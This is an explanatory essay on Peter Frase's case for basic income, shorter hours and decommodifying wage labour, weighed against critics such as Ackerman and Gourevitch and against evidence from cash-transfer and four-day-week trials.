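# Peter Frase on basic income, decommodifying labour and reducing work

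## What does Frase mean by decommodifying labour?

Peter Frase is an American socialist writer who writes mainly about paid work and how people might come to need less of it. He argues that the left should free people from dependence on wage labour, while much of the left asks for more jobs. Wage labour is work done for an employer in exchange for the money one needs to live. Frase supports shorter hours and a universal basic income (UBI) as ways to reduce this dependence. A UBI is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement.

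Frase was among the first people Bhaskar Sunkara recruited to Jacobin, the American socialist magazine Sunkara started in 2010, according to Seth Ackerman, another early editor (Saint-Upéry, 2013, *Ser socialista en Estados Unidos*). In *Project Jacobin*, Sunkara remembers Frase from the left wing of the Democratic Socialists of America. By early 2012 Frase was editing the magazine while studying for a doctorate in sociology at the City University of New York. He built up his case across blog posts, Jacobin essays and one short book, mostly between 2010 and 2018 and often in reply to someone else's article, so no single text contains all of it.

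Frase's book *Four Futures* (2016) grew out of an essay of the same name in Jacobin's *Phase Two* (2012). In the essay, Frase supposes that machines can do the labour and describes four outcomes, depending on whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. An equal society becomes communist if resources are abundant, and socialist, with planned consumption, if they are scarce. Hierarchy with abundant resources leads to "rentism", where owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else for goods that cost almost nothing to make. If resources are scarce, it leads to "exterminism", where the rich no longer need the poor and have reason to fear them. Frase's argument about decommodification does not depend on these scenarios or on automation. He made it in 2011, using an example of two people in adjacent apartments.

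### Labour as a commodity

The idea starts with Karl Marx, who argued that capitalism turns people's ability to work into something they must sell. In chapter six of *Capital Volume One*, Marx tries to explain how an employer can buy and sell everything at its value and still finish with more money than at the start. He reasons that the employer must have bought something whose use creates more value than it cost. For Marx, that thing is labour-power, the capacity to work, which the worker sells for a set time. The sale requires workers who are free in what Marx called a double sense: they may sell their labour-power to whom they like, and they have nothing else to live from. Frase is concerned with the second condition, because a person without land, savings or another income has to take some job, however free the contract.

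Frase took the word "decommodification" from the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, who used it to compare welfare states. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism*, Esping-Andersen (1990) wrote that decommodification occurs when people receive a service as a right and when "a person can maintain a livelihood without reliance on the market". It comes in degrees, but even Esping-Andersen's minimum standard is demanding. Citizens must be able to stop working when they themselves think it necessary, without risking their job, income or general welfare. Sick pay would meet that standard only if it matched normal earnings, required almost no medical proof and lasted as long as the sick person thought necessary. Esping-Andersen noted that academics, civil servants and senior office staff usually have such terms already.

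Few welfare programmes pass this test. Means-tested relief, the main form in the English-speaking countries, pays little and carries a stigma, so all but the most desperate go back to the market. German social insurance paid better, but for most of the twentieth century it tied benefits to past contributions, and so to having had a job. William Beveridge, the architect of Britain's post-war welfare state, is associated with a third model, a flat benefit for all citizens. Esping-Andersen thought this was rarely the most decommodifying model, despite appearances, because the benefit was seldom large enough to make not working a real option. A basic income is also a flat benefit for everyone, so by this test it decommodifies labour only if it is generous.

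Frase (2011) added in *De-commodification in Everyday Life* that labour can never be wholly decommodified under capitalism, because nothing would then compel anyone to work for somebody else and the accumulation of capital would stop. Accumulation might continue, however, if enough people who could live acceptably without a job still took one for the extra money. Frase finds the concept useful because of this limit. Unemployment insurance, public health care and pensions each decommodify labour a little, and a socialist can ask how far the process might go before it conflicts with capitalism itself.

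That puts Frase between two older uses of the word. According to Siegel (2025), in *The politics of free time and the de-commodification of labour*, Marxists have used it to mean the abolition of wage labour, and social democrats to mean protections inside a capitalist economy. Siegel cites Frase's 2011 post in support of the Marxist use, as showing that "de-commodified labour" is an oxymoron. This reading is too strong, since Frase explicitly says that partial decommodification exists. Frase combines the social democrats' measure of decommodification with the Marxists' goal of abolishing wage labour.

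### Two neighbours, a kitchen and a bathroom

Researchers who followed Esping-Andersen mostly asked whether the state pushes people into the labour market or lets them survive outside it. In the 2011 post, Frase looked at the same issue from the worker's side, as a choice about whether to sell one's labour, and then asked more broadly how much of life people run through the market. He uses the example of two neighbours who each need meals and a clean bathroom. In scenario A, each cooks and cleans at home. In scenario B, one cooks for both, the other cleans for both, and each pays the other. In scenario C, each cooks and cleans in the other's apartment, and each pays the other for the work.

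Frase gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. The first neighbour takes one hour to cook a dinner and two to clean a bathroom, the second takes two hours to cook and one to clean, and either job costs $10.

| Scenario | Hours the pair work | Money that changes hands | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: each for themselves | 6 | $0 | the person doing it |
| B: each specialises for pay | 4 | $20 | the customer, for half the tasks |
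| C: each pays the other for everything | 6 | $40 | the customer, for all the tasks |

All three end with two dinners and two clean bathrooms. But gross domestic product (GDP), which leaves out unpaid housework, doesn't change in A and rises by $20 in B and $40 in C.

B is the efficient arrangement, because each neighbour does what they are relatively good at. Frase agrees, but he points out drawbacks. The cook must have dinner ready when the customer wants it, the customer must check that the cleaner has done a proper job, and whoever cleans the bathrooms has the worse job, since most people would rather cook. C doubles these drawbacks without any gain in efficiency. Its one merit is that it creates the most jobs, which matters where people cannot live without a wage and somebody has to keep creating jobs. Frase thought this explained much of the American economic debate in 2011.

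Frase was arguing against the blogger Matt Yglesias, who expected workers in a richer future to earn their living as yoga instructors, personal shoppers and interior designers. Frase found the prediction plausible, and thought such an economy might even distribute incomes fairly equally, but he objected that Yglesias treated it as inevitable when people could choose or refuse it. As evidence that rich countries do choose differently, he cited the Netherlands, where both incomes and working hours were lower than in the United States and where people, he thought, arguably lived at least as well. The comparison supports his claim that a choice exists, but it is much weaker evidence that shorter hours account for Dutch well-being, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

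Frase sympathised with A. If the aim were to spend as few hours as possible on chores, B would be better by an hour per person in the invented figures. A's appeal must therefore be that people control those hours, cooking when they feel like it and cleaning to their own standard. Frase also expected people in a less commodified society to work less, because someone who meets more needs without money has a lower cost of living and can sell fewer hours. "Work less" here means less paid work, since people would still have to cook dinner. This is why the post ends by linking decommodification to "the politics of time". People use their wages to buy services they have no time left to perform, and the more they rely on those services, the more hours they have to sell.

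The example makes scenario A look better by having the neighbours live alone. In many families, doing things at home has meant that a woman does them for everyone, unpaid. Siegel points out that being able to sell their labour for a wage helped free women from traditional patriarchy in the twentieth century. Frase's definition allows for this, because a choice about whether to sell one's labour includes the choice to sell it. But scenario A leaves out how people who live together divide the cooking.

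### Three things called work

If unpaid cooking is also work, the slogan "less work" is ambiguous. Frase (2014) addressed this ambiguity in *Workin' It*, a February post written after the Congressional Budget Office found that the Affordable Care Act would lead some Americans to quit their jobs, which set commentators arguing about the dignity of work. The post separates three meanings of work. Work can be socially necessary activity, which keeps human life and civilisation going; paid activity, which people do for money in order to live; or disciplined activity, which takes self-control and the patience to put off a reward. People constantly confuse these meanings, and Frase showed that they are distinct by finding an example for every combination.

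| Necessary | Paid | Disciplined | Frase's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | teaching |
| yes | yes | no | living off investments |
| yes | no | yes | raising one's own children |
| yes | no | no | sex |
| no | yes | yes | designing high-frequency trading algorithms |
| no | yes | no | being famous for being famous |
| no | no | yes | amateur photography, competitive Scrabble |
| no | no | no | masturbation |

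The childminding parent and the Scrabble player show that necessity and discipline can each exist without a wage, and the trading algorithms show that people can earn a great deal for things society could do without. The two examples of pay without discipline are less convincing. An investor's income is more a return on property than payment for doing anything, and investing is "necessary" only in the sense that capitalism depends on it. Frase also admits that celebrities' effortless manner often hides a careful performance. Paid work without discipline seems hard to find, and Frase's explanation is that employers demand discipline even in pointless jobs, to keep control or to make the people they pay look as if they are doing something.

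The sense of the word that involves discipline came from Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist who had criticised anti-work writers on the blog The Current Moment in March 2013. On Frase's account, Gourevitch thought these writers were embracing hedonism and immediate satisfaction, and defended the value of "discipline" and the "renunciation of desire" against them. Frase conceded almost all of this, agreeing that sticking with a difficult project is part of developing one's creative powers, but denied that it has anything to do with wages. Someone who practises the violin every morning for ten years, for example, meets Gourevitch's standard without an employer.

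This answers the charge of hedonism, but Gourevitch continued the argument in a critique of anti-work politics and basic income in the journal Catalyst in 2022, and in a 2023 interview with Public Seminar, *We'll Always Need to Work*. By then an associate professor at Brown University, he was also writing a book on "shared labor socialism". Both that phrase and the interview's title emphasise necessary work, which the 2014 post discusses least fully. Hospitals need cleaning whether or not anyone has to take a job. Frase wrote only that automating such work might or might not be desirable, depending on the case, and proposed no rule for sharing out the work that remains.

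In the 2014 post, Frase explains that when he writes of reducing or eliminating work, he nearly always means wage labour. He held the same position in July 2017, when his post *Left of the Dial* called for abolishing wage labour but not socially necessary or personally fulfilling labour. The 2014 post acknowledges that this distinction is hard to live by at present. Where everyone needs a wage, every job is necessary to the person who holds it, including jobs that produce nothing anybody wants. Only people who can leave paid work altogether, an ability Frase calls Exit, could find out which of their activities they value for some other reason.

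### Where the view comes from

Frase claims no originality for this view, which is known as post-work politics. Its aim is for the left to reduce and finally abolish wage labour, not just improve it. The idea goes back to Paul Lafargue, Marx's son-in-law, who published *The Right to Be Lazy* in 1880. Frase learned from Moishe Postone, a Marxist theorist at the University of Chicago, to read Marx as a critic of labour itself, who wanted more than to give workers the full value of their product. Frase wrote of Postone in March 2018, "I have him in my bones". The French philosopher André Gorz supplied a left-wing case for basic income and a theory of reform. The closest model is Kathi Weeks, a feminist political theorist. In *The Problem with Work*, Weeks (2011) refused to take for granted that waged work is a social good, and faulted Marxists and feminists for fighting over its terms while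 accepting it as inevitable. In *The Politics of Getting a Life*, a 2012 review of the book for Jacobin, Frase places Weeks in Lafargue's tradition and approves of Weeks's decision to ask for less work, rather than more work or better work.

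## Why does Frase want less work instead of more jobs?

The year before reviewing Weeks, Frase (2011) made a blunter case for less work in *Stop Digging*, a short polemic for the Democratic Socialists of America. About 20 million people in the United States were then looking for full-time work without success, and most of the left was calling for more jobs. Frase thought the left had settled on this demand almost without debate, and he asked what people want when they ask for jobs.

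### Three reasons to create a job

A new job can give someone an income and self-respect, and it can get useful work done. Frase considers these reasons separately and concludes that only getting useful work done requires a job.

Frase argued that most unemployed people want money rather than a place to turn up every day and be told what to do, and that a government can give them money without inventing jobs for them.

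Frase accepted that people may get more self-respect from a wage than from a handout, but thought this was largely because society treats wage labour as a unique source of worth. Parents, carers, community gardeners and Wikipedia editors do valuable unpaid work. Later that July, Frase made the same argument in reply to Reihan Salam of the conservative magazine National Review, who had suggested that a young parent in a dull supermarket job could take pride in providing for the child. Frase answered that the parent was already contributing by looking after the child, which takes more skill than bagging groceries.

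Frase conceded that volunteers could not do everything society needs, so some work has to be paid for. But he doubted that there was enough of this work to employ 20 million people. American factories were producing more than ever with fewer workers, and bridge repair work ends once the bridges are sound. Green investment mostly converts existing construction jobs into green ones. The left also wants to eliminate many existing jobs in the military, finance and prisons, and a single public health insurer would eliminate more. Frase warned that if the left judges every policy by the jobs it creates, its opponents can attack these reforms as "job-killing".

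That warning is more convincing than the claim that useful work is scarce. Frase gave no estimate of how much useful work was going undone, and in the same essay he named housework and the care of children and old people as the largest category of valuable unpaid work. A government could create useful jobs by paying for much more care, though Frase could still object that paid carers have a boss.

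The title refers to John Maynard Keynes's remark that a government could cure unemployment by burying banknotes in bottles and letting private firms dig them up. Frase thought socialists should be able to do better, and proposed a shorter working week, more generous unemployment benefits and eventually a guaranteed income for everyone, whether or not they worked.

### Full employment with fewer workers

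In *Against Jobs, For Full Employment*, Frase (2011) called full employment "of paramount importance" after some readers concluded that he opposed it, but said it does not simply mean a large number of jobs. Full employment is a labour market in which employers' demand for workers meets or exceeds the number of people seeking work. A government can therefore approach it by raising demand, as job programmes do, or by reducing labour supply, the amount of paid work people offer to do at given wages.

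Frase's example was health insurance, which many Americans got through their employer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 95 jobs and 100 people who want one, so five are unemployed. The government could create five more jobs, or it could offer everyone public health insurance, which would let five people who work only for the insurance quit. The five unemployed people could then take those jobs, and all 95 people who still want a job would have one without the government creating any.

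Frase said this works "all things being equal", but in practice they may not be. Health insurance doesn't pay for food, so the people who quit need savings, a pension or a partner's wage. If they spend less, local shops may need fewer staff. Employers may also leave some vacancies unfilled. Still, the example shows that a reform can help the unemployed even when it is forecast to reduce employment. Sharing existing work among more people could have a similar effect.

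Frase wanted full employment because it gives workers power, an argument he took from the Polish economist Michal Kalecki. Kalecki was writing in 1943, when it had become clear that governments could maintain full employment through public spending. *Rediscovering Kalecki*, in The Political Quarterly, summarises his argument that dismissal is a weak threat when workers can easily find other jobs. Workers would become more confident and strike more often for better pay and conditions. Kalecki expected profits to be higher on average under full employment than under laissez-faire, but thought business leaders would resist it anyway because they valued "discipline in the factories" more than profits. Frase saw the same conflict in 2011, when people with jobs were working harder than before but few were quitting, because millions of others wanted their jobs.

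Kalecki's reasoning should apply just as well when workers become scarce because some have left the workforce. It may apply even more strongly, since anyone who can live without a job has less to fear from losing one. But employers would then have the same reason to fight public insurance and generous benefits as to fight public works.

Jacobin's *For Jobs and Freedom*, an early reply to "Stop Digging", argued that Frase had the politics backwards, because workers think most about jobs when jobs are scarce. A mass movement for free time could therefore grow only out of "a permanent plenitude of paid, alienated work". Frase's later post accepts much of this, since it makes full employment a condition for winning shorter hours. The order of events remains in question, because Frase's method requires people to win better benefits while they are still weak. Job creation also requires a government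 to act against employers' wishes, but it offers the unemployed something most of them are already asking for. In 2012 Frase conceded that job creation might be necessary in the short term.

A smaller labour supply isn't always a gain for workers either. By early 2013 the share of American adults working or looking for work had fallen below 64 percent, from about 67 percent in the late 1990s. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat took this as a sign that a society without work was arriving. In *Post-Work*, Frase (2013) blamed most of the fall on the recession, and distinguished people who choose to leave work from people who get by on small benefits, charity and hustling because nobody will hire them. People in the second group do little for workers' bargaining power, because many would come back as soon as jobs appeared.

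### Why are the unemployed unhappy?

Frase thought the most persuasive argument against reducing work was that unemployment makes people miserable and they don't get used to it. In *Category Errors*, Frase (2012) asked why. If working is good for people in itself, even a pointless job may be better than a cheque. If the harm comes mainly from stigma, it would make more sense to attack the belief that only people with jobs contribute to society.

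Frase's evidence came from a VoxEU column by three economists, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, which summarised a study of what happens when unemployed people retire. The study, *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011), used a German survey that interviews about 20,000 people every year and asks them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. It compared each person's answers before and after they retired, for 696 people who had been long-term unemployed and 2,108 who had retired from a job. Someone who retires from unemployment still has no job and has as much free time as before, but nobody expects a pensioner to work. If unemployed people are unhappy because they are expected to work and don't, they should feel better once they retire.

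They did. Average satisfaction among the long-term unemployed rose from 6.1 to 6.5, while among people retiring from a job it stayed at about 7.2. After adjusting for health, income and other circumstances, the economists reported these gains:

| Person retiring from long-term unemployment | Gain in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Man living with a partner | about 0.3 |
| The same man, if he had been looking for a job | nearly 0.7 |
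| Woman unemployed for the first time | hardly any |
| Woman unemployed several times, who had been looking for a job | up to 0.9 |

For comparison, marriage raises average life satisfaction by about 0.2 points. Frase concluded that the unemployed become happier "as soon as they stop thinking of themselves as workers", and that much of the harm of unemployment therefore comes from how society regards them. He also argued that the government should lower the retirement age, since older Americans were struggling to find jobs.

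Another possible explanation for the table's results is that people were glad to stop applying for jobs. In the study's estimate for men and women together, having looked for work added 0.43 points to the gain, compared with 0.25 for retiring from long-term unemployment itself. The job-search figure is imprecise, and so is the 0.9 for women, since more than half of it comes from a job-search estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because people who keep looking for work probably also mind more about not having it. Their extra gain could be relief from rejection letters or from shame.

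But men who had not been looking for work gained too, which relief from job search cannot explain. Escaping the stigma of unemployment could explain it, but retirement also brings a secure pension and an end to dealings with the benefits office. Hetschko and colleagues cite regional comparisons that give stigma more support. In Britain, the gap in satisfaction between people with and without jobs is narrower where unemployment is high. If job search were the main problem, the gap should be wider in those places, because finding work there is presumably harder. The narrower gap makes more sense if unemployment is less shameful where it is common.

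The economists went further than Frase and said the norm of having a job was "solely responsible" for the lasting unhappiness. They reasoned that satisfaction recovers when people retire, even though retirement doesn't restore a daily routine or contact with colleagues. This counts against Douthat, who had argued that even a grinding job gives people structure and a place to make friends. But the people in the study were at least 50, mostly around 60, and all said they did not intend to work again. A 30-year-old might miss a routine far more. In a later article, *Looking back in anger* (2019), the same economists also found that people who had lost their jobs involuntarily were less satisfied even after retiring, while people who had influenced or initiated their unemployment were not. That fits Frase's distinction between choosing to leave work and having to, though people who can choose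 probably have other advantages.

### Shorter hours or a way out?

Seth Ackerman, Frase's fellow editor, answered the stigma argument the same month in Jacobin's *The Work of Anti-Work*. In the passages Frase quoted in 2014, Ackerman's main point was that people resent anyone with "undeserved" advantages in the distribution of work. He expected that there would always be a demand for "the equal liability of all to work", so he wanted people to gain their freedom from wage labour through shorter hours for those with jobs. Economists call this a reduction at the intensive margin, as opposed to the extensive margin, where fewer people have jobs at all.

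Frase agreed about shorter hours but thought people needed Exit as well. Frase argued that having more say over hours and conditions lets workers improve a job, but not question whether anyone needs to do it. Frase also objected that Ackerman's two margins count only waged work, so someone who quits to look after a sick relative has left the labour force, even though they may be working as hard as ever.

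The example is a good answer to the idea that everyone outside employment is idle, but it avoids the hard case, since few people resent a carer. Ackerman's argument concerns the person who could share the work and prefers not to. Frase offered mainly a hope in response, writing that they would "like to believe" the ideology of work could be taken apart. Ackerman's "always" is no better supported, at least in the passages Frase quotes.

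The German study shows that people can stop feeling bad about not working once they belong to a group that others excuse from work. But society excuses pensioners on roughly equal terms, because almost everyone can expect to become one. Lowering the retirement age, as Frase proposed, would give people Exit for part of their lives without much conflict with Ackerman's principle. A right to leave work at any age, for as long as one likes, would be harder to reconcile with it.

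Shorter hours for everyone may not suit every worker. Frase cited research by the sociologist Jeremy Reynolds, who found that most American workers wanted a different schedule, but that some wanted more hours, not fewer. Frase thought low-paid workers who wanted more hours needed higher wages and predictable shifts more than they needed extra work. That is plausible, but it means a shorter week would help them only if their pay did not fall.

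### Who does the necessary work?

The Communist Manifesto demands "equal liability of all to work", and in 2022 Alex Gourevitch based a larger objection on the same principle. A basic income is worth only what people can buy with it, and somebody has to grow the food, build the houses and staff the hospitals. So any one person can live without working, but only if enough others work.

Gourevitch then asked what would make them do it. Societies get people to work through force, a sense of duty or rewards. Post-work socialists want to remove economic force with a basic income and to weaken the work ethic. That leaves rewards, and Gourevitch doubted that higher pay alone would reliably draw enough people into the right jobs. Necessary work might also grow, since free people would want laboratories, instruments and sports grounds. In *Socialism Won’t Get Rid of Work*, Gourevitch argued instead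 for "shared labor socialism", in which people control production democratically and everyone does part of the necessary work. Gourevitch thought an eight-hour day might shrink to four hours if everyone were ready to do their part.

Frase partly answered this in earlier texts. "Stop Digging" says that some useful things will not get done unless someone is paid to do them, so Frase was relying on rewards from the start. Rewards are probably enough for the reforms Frase wanted in 2011. Public health insurance and better unemployment benefits would lead some people to quit, but most would still need or want a wage, and employers could raise pay for jobs they had trouble filling.

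The answer is less convincing for Frase's more ambitious goals. He wanted eventually to abolish wage labour, and in 2012 he also called for an "ideological campaign" against the work ethic. The more that campaign succeeded, the more a hospital would have to pay its cleaners to come in, and if wage labour were abolished, it could not pay them wages at all. *Four Futures* avoids the problem by assuming that machines do the work. Gourevitch's objection is therefore strong against a society without wage labour, but much weaker against making it easier to leave a job in today's society.

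### Who does the housework?

Necessary work includes work done at home, which creates a problem for shorter hours that Frase raised before the critics did. In *Working Time and Feminism*, Frase (2011) pointed out that women still did most of the unpaid cooking, cleaning and care. If people can choose to cut their paid hours, women are more likely to do so, and employers may then favour men because they expect them to work longer. Frase admired the Netherlands for its part-time jobs but saw this risk there too. Men who do cut their hours may not spend the extra time on housework.

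Frase's remedy was parental leave that only fathers can use. At the time, Swedish couples had 480 days of paid leave for each child, including 60 reserved for the father, and women took 75 percent of the days. Sweden raised the reserved part to 90 days for each parent in 2016, but by 2021 women still took about 70 percent, only slightly less than ten years earlier. Frase had expected something like this, and was willing to pay fathers more than their normal wage while they were on leave.

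Reserved leave also covers only a short part of most people's lives. It doesn't settle who cooks when the children are twelve, or who gives up a job when a grandparent falls ill. Ackerman's shorter week for everyone has an advantage here because it cuts men's hours as well as women's. A right to leave work instead lets each couple decide who leaves, and the lower earner is often the woman.

A trial of the four-day week suggests that working less improves employees' well-being. In *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. Juliet Schor had earlier written a book on working less, which Frase recommended in 2011. The organisations reorganised their work to save time, then tried a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. Employees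 reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, and those whose own hours fell most reported the largest improvements. Employees at 12 comparison companies showed no such pattern.

However, the organisations volunteered, so they were probably well suited to a four-day week, and employees who liked the extra day off had a reason to give good reports. The trial supports the part of the programme on which Frase and Ackerman agree. Everyone in it kept a job and a full wage, so it cannot show how many people would leave paid work if they could, or whether their neighbours would resent those who did. To find that out, researchers would have to give people money to live on whether or not they worked, as cash trials have begun to do.

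## Could a basic income lead to the end of wage labour?

Frase hoped a basic income would do more than help some people quit their jobs, and in *Curious Utopias* (2013) he considered whether a grant introduced under capitalism could slowly make wage labour unnecessary. The essay starts from a distinction Gorz drew in an early book, *Strategy for Labor*. Gorz thought armed insurrection was no longer a real option in Western Europe, so socialists there needed to know which reforms could lead beyond capitalism.

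In Gorz's terms, a reformist reform is limited to what the existing system can absorb, while a non-reformist reform starts from what people need and shifts power so that they can go on to win more. For example, a tax credit for people in low-paid jobs raises their incomes, but it also increases the number of applicants for those jobs, because only people with jobs can get it. An unconditional grant of the same size makes it easier to turn down a bad job.

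Critics of basic income often say it would undermine itself because people would leave paid work, tax revenue would fall, and the government could no longer afford the grant. Frase replied that this prospect is "precisely what makes basic income a non-reformist reform", because it pushes the economy away from wage labour.

But a grant that runs out of money could also push people straight back to their employers. Gorz guards against this in his definition by assuming that workers are strong enough to establish, maintain and extend a reform. Frase therefore needed to explain how people could keep living well while the tax base shrank, and who would have the power to complete the change.

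### The capitalist road to communism

For the economic part, Frase turned to *A Capitalist Road to Communism* (1986), an essay by the political theorist Robert van der Veen and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. By communism they meant a society that meets everyone's basic needs and gives each person a share regardless of how much they work. Marxists usually expected to get there through socialism, in which workers collectively own the means of production and receive goods according to their labour. According to the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright's summary in *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*, they claimed that a generous grant could establish the communist principle inside capitalism, without first going through collective ownership.

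Their thought experiment assumes a grant that covers everyone's basic needs and can be paid without sending the economy into a downward spiral. Nobody then has to take an unpleasant job to survive, so employers must pay more to fill such jobs. Pay for attractive work falls, because people can afford to accept low wages for work they enjoy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cleaning a slaughterhouse at night and teaching the guitar both pay $15 an hour. Once people receive a basic income, nobody will clean for less than $25, but many will teach for $8. The slaughterhouse now has a reason to buy a machine that cleans for $20 an hour, which it didn't have when cleaners cost $15. Some of the guitar teachers find that they would happily teach for nothing.

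Frase imagined both trends continuing until no wage labour remained. Machines would do the work nobody wants, and people would do the rest unpaid because they like it.

Much work is neither as unpleasant as slaughterhouse work nor as enjoyable as playing the guitar. Many nurses like nursing, but fewer would want to work every other weekend unpaid, and a ward needs staff at four in the morning. If machines cannot do a job and too few people volunteer for it, the hospital has to keep paying people to do it. Wage labour would survive in such jobs, though on much better terms for the worker, and Gourevitch's question about who does the necessary work would remain open.

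### Do high wages make employers automate?

The part of the argument about unpleasant work depends on a claim Frase made many times between 2011 and 2016, that employers automate when labour is expensive. In a 2015 post, he wrote that a boss will prefer a machine if it costs less than a worker or is easier to control. His example came from a New Yorker article about Chinese manufacturers in Egypt, who complained that local women would work only during the day. One manufacturer planned to add machinery to get as much as possible out of the short working day.

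Frase applied this reasoning to the American campaign for a $15 minimum wage. In April 2016, after Hillary Clinton appeared to endorse the figure, some left-leaning economists worried that it was dangerously high, since some employers might close and others might replace their staff with machines such as a burger-making robot. Frase agreed that this might happen and welcomed it. Workers who kept their jobs would have more money, and the loss of other jobs would force people to ask why a decent living should depend on having a job. Frase hoped the campaign would lead to shorter hours and a basic income.

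Without those further reforms, a worker replaced by a robot just loses a wage. With a grant, the worker already has an income when the robot arrives. A grant also raises pay mainly for jobs people dislike, while a minimum wage applies to pleasant and unpleasant jobs alike.

Frase's evidence that wages drive automation is suggestive at best. Productivity in the United States was growing slowly when Frase wrote, as one would expect if cheap labour gave employers little reason to buy machines. But slow growth has other possible causes, and high productivity can itself raise wages. Frase also cited a Washington Post report that fast-food restaurants had cut fewer than two employees each, on average, over the previous decade. This may be because wages were too low to make robots worthwhile or because the robots weren't good enough.

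The case for a $15 minimum wage also has some tension in it. Frase noted that a large body of research, going back to the economists David Card and Alan Krueger in the early 1990s, suggests that fears of job losses from minimum wages are overblown. This helps the campaign, but it also suggests that moderate increases do not lead to much automation. Frase's argument depends on a wage high enough to change how employers produce things, and Frase did not estimate how high that is.

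### A grant that shrinks with the economy

If machines and volunteers took over more and more work, GDP would fall, because it counts what people buy and sell. A grant tied to GDP would fall too. Frase thought people need not become poorer, because the cost of living would also be falling. As more of what they wanted became free, they would depend less on the grant, which would eventually disappear.

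In another invented example, the government fixes the grant at 30 percent of GDP per head. GDP per head starts at 100, so everyone receives 30, enough to cover the essentials of life, which cost 25. GDP per head then falls to 60, which cuts the grant to 18.

| Situation | Grant | Cost of essentials | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall in GDP | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| All prices fall by 40 percent | 18 | 15 | 3 |
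| Rent, which is 10 of the 25, does not fall | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Only luxuries become free | 18 | 25 | −7 |

If all prices fall by 40 percent, people can still buy everything they need. But if rent makes up 10 of the 25 and landlords don't lower it, the other essentials fall from 15 to 9, the total comes to 19, and the grant is too small. The last row is worse, because people might put on plays and teach the guitar for free, which would reduce GDP without making bread any cheaper.

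The argument therefore works only if essentials become cheap enough for the smaller grant to cover them. In this example, their cost has to fall by at least 28 percent, from 25 to 18. If rent stays at 10, the other essentials have to become 47 percent cheaper.

Technology alone cannot guarantee that. A machine may make medicine for almost nothing, but the patent owner can charge a high price, as in the "rentist" future of *Four Futures*. Land is an even harder problem because nobody can make more of it in the middle of a city. The government could cover the missing 1 by raising the grant to about 32 percent of GDP, or the missing 7 by raising it to about 42 percent. But it would be taking a larger share of a smaller economy, and landlords and patent holders would have good reason to resist.

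*Revisiting the capitalist road to communism* (Van der Veen and Groot, 2024), a later update, describes a different ending. In its statement of the original thesis, the grant rises until it nearly equals average disposable income, so having a job makes little financial difference. Its model separates machines that help workers from machines that replace them, and raises the grant as technology saves labour. In the baseline simulation, the transition is economically feasible.

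They are more cautious about politics, partly because welfare states have become more unequal and less hospitable to basic income since 1986. They consider the transition politically viable "to some extent" if technical change is combined with market socialist reforms, depending on who has power over technology. In the most promising version, workers and automated machinery become more productive at similar rates, and society approaches communism before human labour disappears. This is a more plausible destination than Frase's because nurses can still be paid, but reaching it requires some of the changes in ownership that the original road was supposed to avoid.

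### What people do when they receive cash

For a basic income to end wage labour, people would first have to start refusing jobs, and researchers have tested whether a grant leads them to do so. Frase cited Mincome, a Canadian experiment of the 1970s that guaranteed families a minimum income and reduced the payment as they earned more. In the town of Dauphin, Manitoba, every household could apply. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the results of a large American trial in 2024, and the German charity Mein Grundeinkommen and its research partners published those of a smaller trial in 2025.

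| Trial | Payment | Who received it | Duration | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mincome, Dauphin | A guarantee of about half the median family income, reduced as earnings rose | Any eligible household in the town | 3 years | Labour force participation fell by 11 percentage points |
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month | 1,000 people on low incomes; 2,000 others received $50 a month | 3 years | Participation fell by 2 percentage points, and hours by about 1.3 a week |
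| Germany | €1,200 a month | 122 people aged 21 to 40 living alone; about 1,580 others received no grant | 3 years | No reduction in hours, which stayed at about 40 a week |

Some people work less when they have the money, but nothing in the table shows anything close to a mass departure from work. Across the five main guaranteed-income experiments in the United States and Canada in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates of the fall in labour supply ranged from almost nothing to about 30 percent. These results should reassure anyone who fears that a grant would quickly destroy its own tax base, but they are less encouraging for Frase, whose argument depends on large numbers of people eventually leaving wage labour.

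The trials also give some evidence of what people do with the time. In Winnipeg, where Mincome assigned families to the grant at random, more recipients gave family care, education or simply not wanting to work as their reason for being out of a job. The largest increase was in a category that covered bad pay and conditions, labour disputes and a lack of jobs. In the American trial, most of the extra time went to leisure. People may reasonably want a rest, so these findings don't count against a grant, but they offer little sign that people start doing unpaid the work that others do for a wage.

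Small trials cannot settle that question or show how a permanent grant would affect wages and automation. If two people in a warehouse of 500 workers receive $1,000 a month, their employer can replace them at the old wage if they quit, and has no reason to redesign the warehouse. If all 500 receive it, along with everyone who might replace them, the employer may have to raise pay. Trials are also funded from outside, so nobody's taxes rise to pay for them.

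The time limit also affects how much people work, though it is hard to know in which direction. Knowing the payments will stop in three years, some people may keep jobs they would otherwise leave, and others may take time off to study while the money lasts, working less than they would under a permanent grant.

Dauphin comes closest to a test of the wider effects, because so many people in one place could claim. The Canadian sociologist David Calnitsky found that businesses there raised the wages they offered, compared with businesses in similar towns without the grant. This supports the first step of the 1986 argument. It does not show whether employers would then automate, which could take far longer than three years and might depend on machines that did not yet exist.

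### Can a basic income create the power to defend it?

Frase called the capitalist road "truly a utopia", partly because it leaves so much out. It doesn't account for ecological limits, which may make abundance impossible however little labour production needs, or for the risk that more "voluntary" work would mean more unpaid work for women. It also doesn't explain why capitalists would accept gradually losing their profits and social power. Frase pointed to a basic income experiment in Namibia, where white landowners were hostile to even a very small grant and denied the evidence that it helped.

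Three years later, Frase (2016) described a much less smooth way that capitalism might end. *Building the Crisis* responds to an article in *Dissent* magazine by Patrick Iber and Mike Konczal, who used Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign to explain the ideas of Karl Polanyi, author of *The Great Transformation*. Polanyi argued that a completely free market is impossible because people resist being turned into commodities, and he understood socialism as the effort to bring markets under democratic control.

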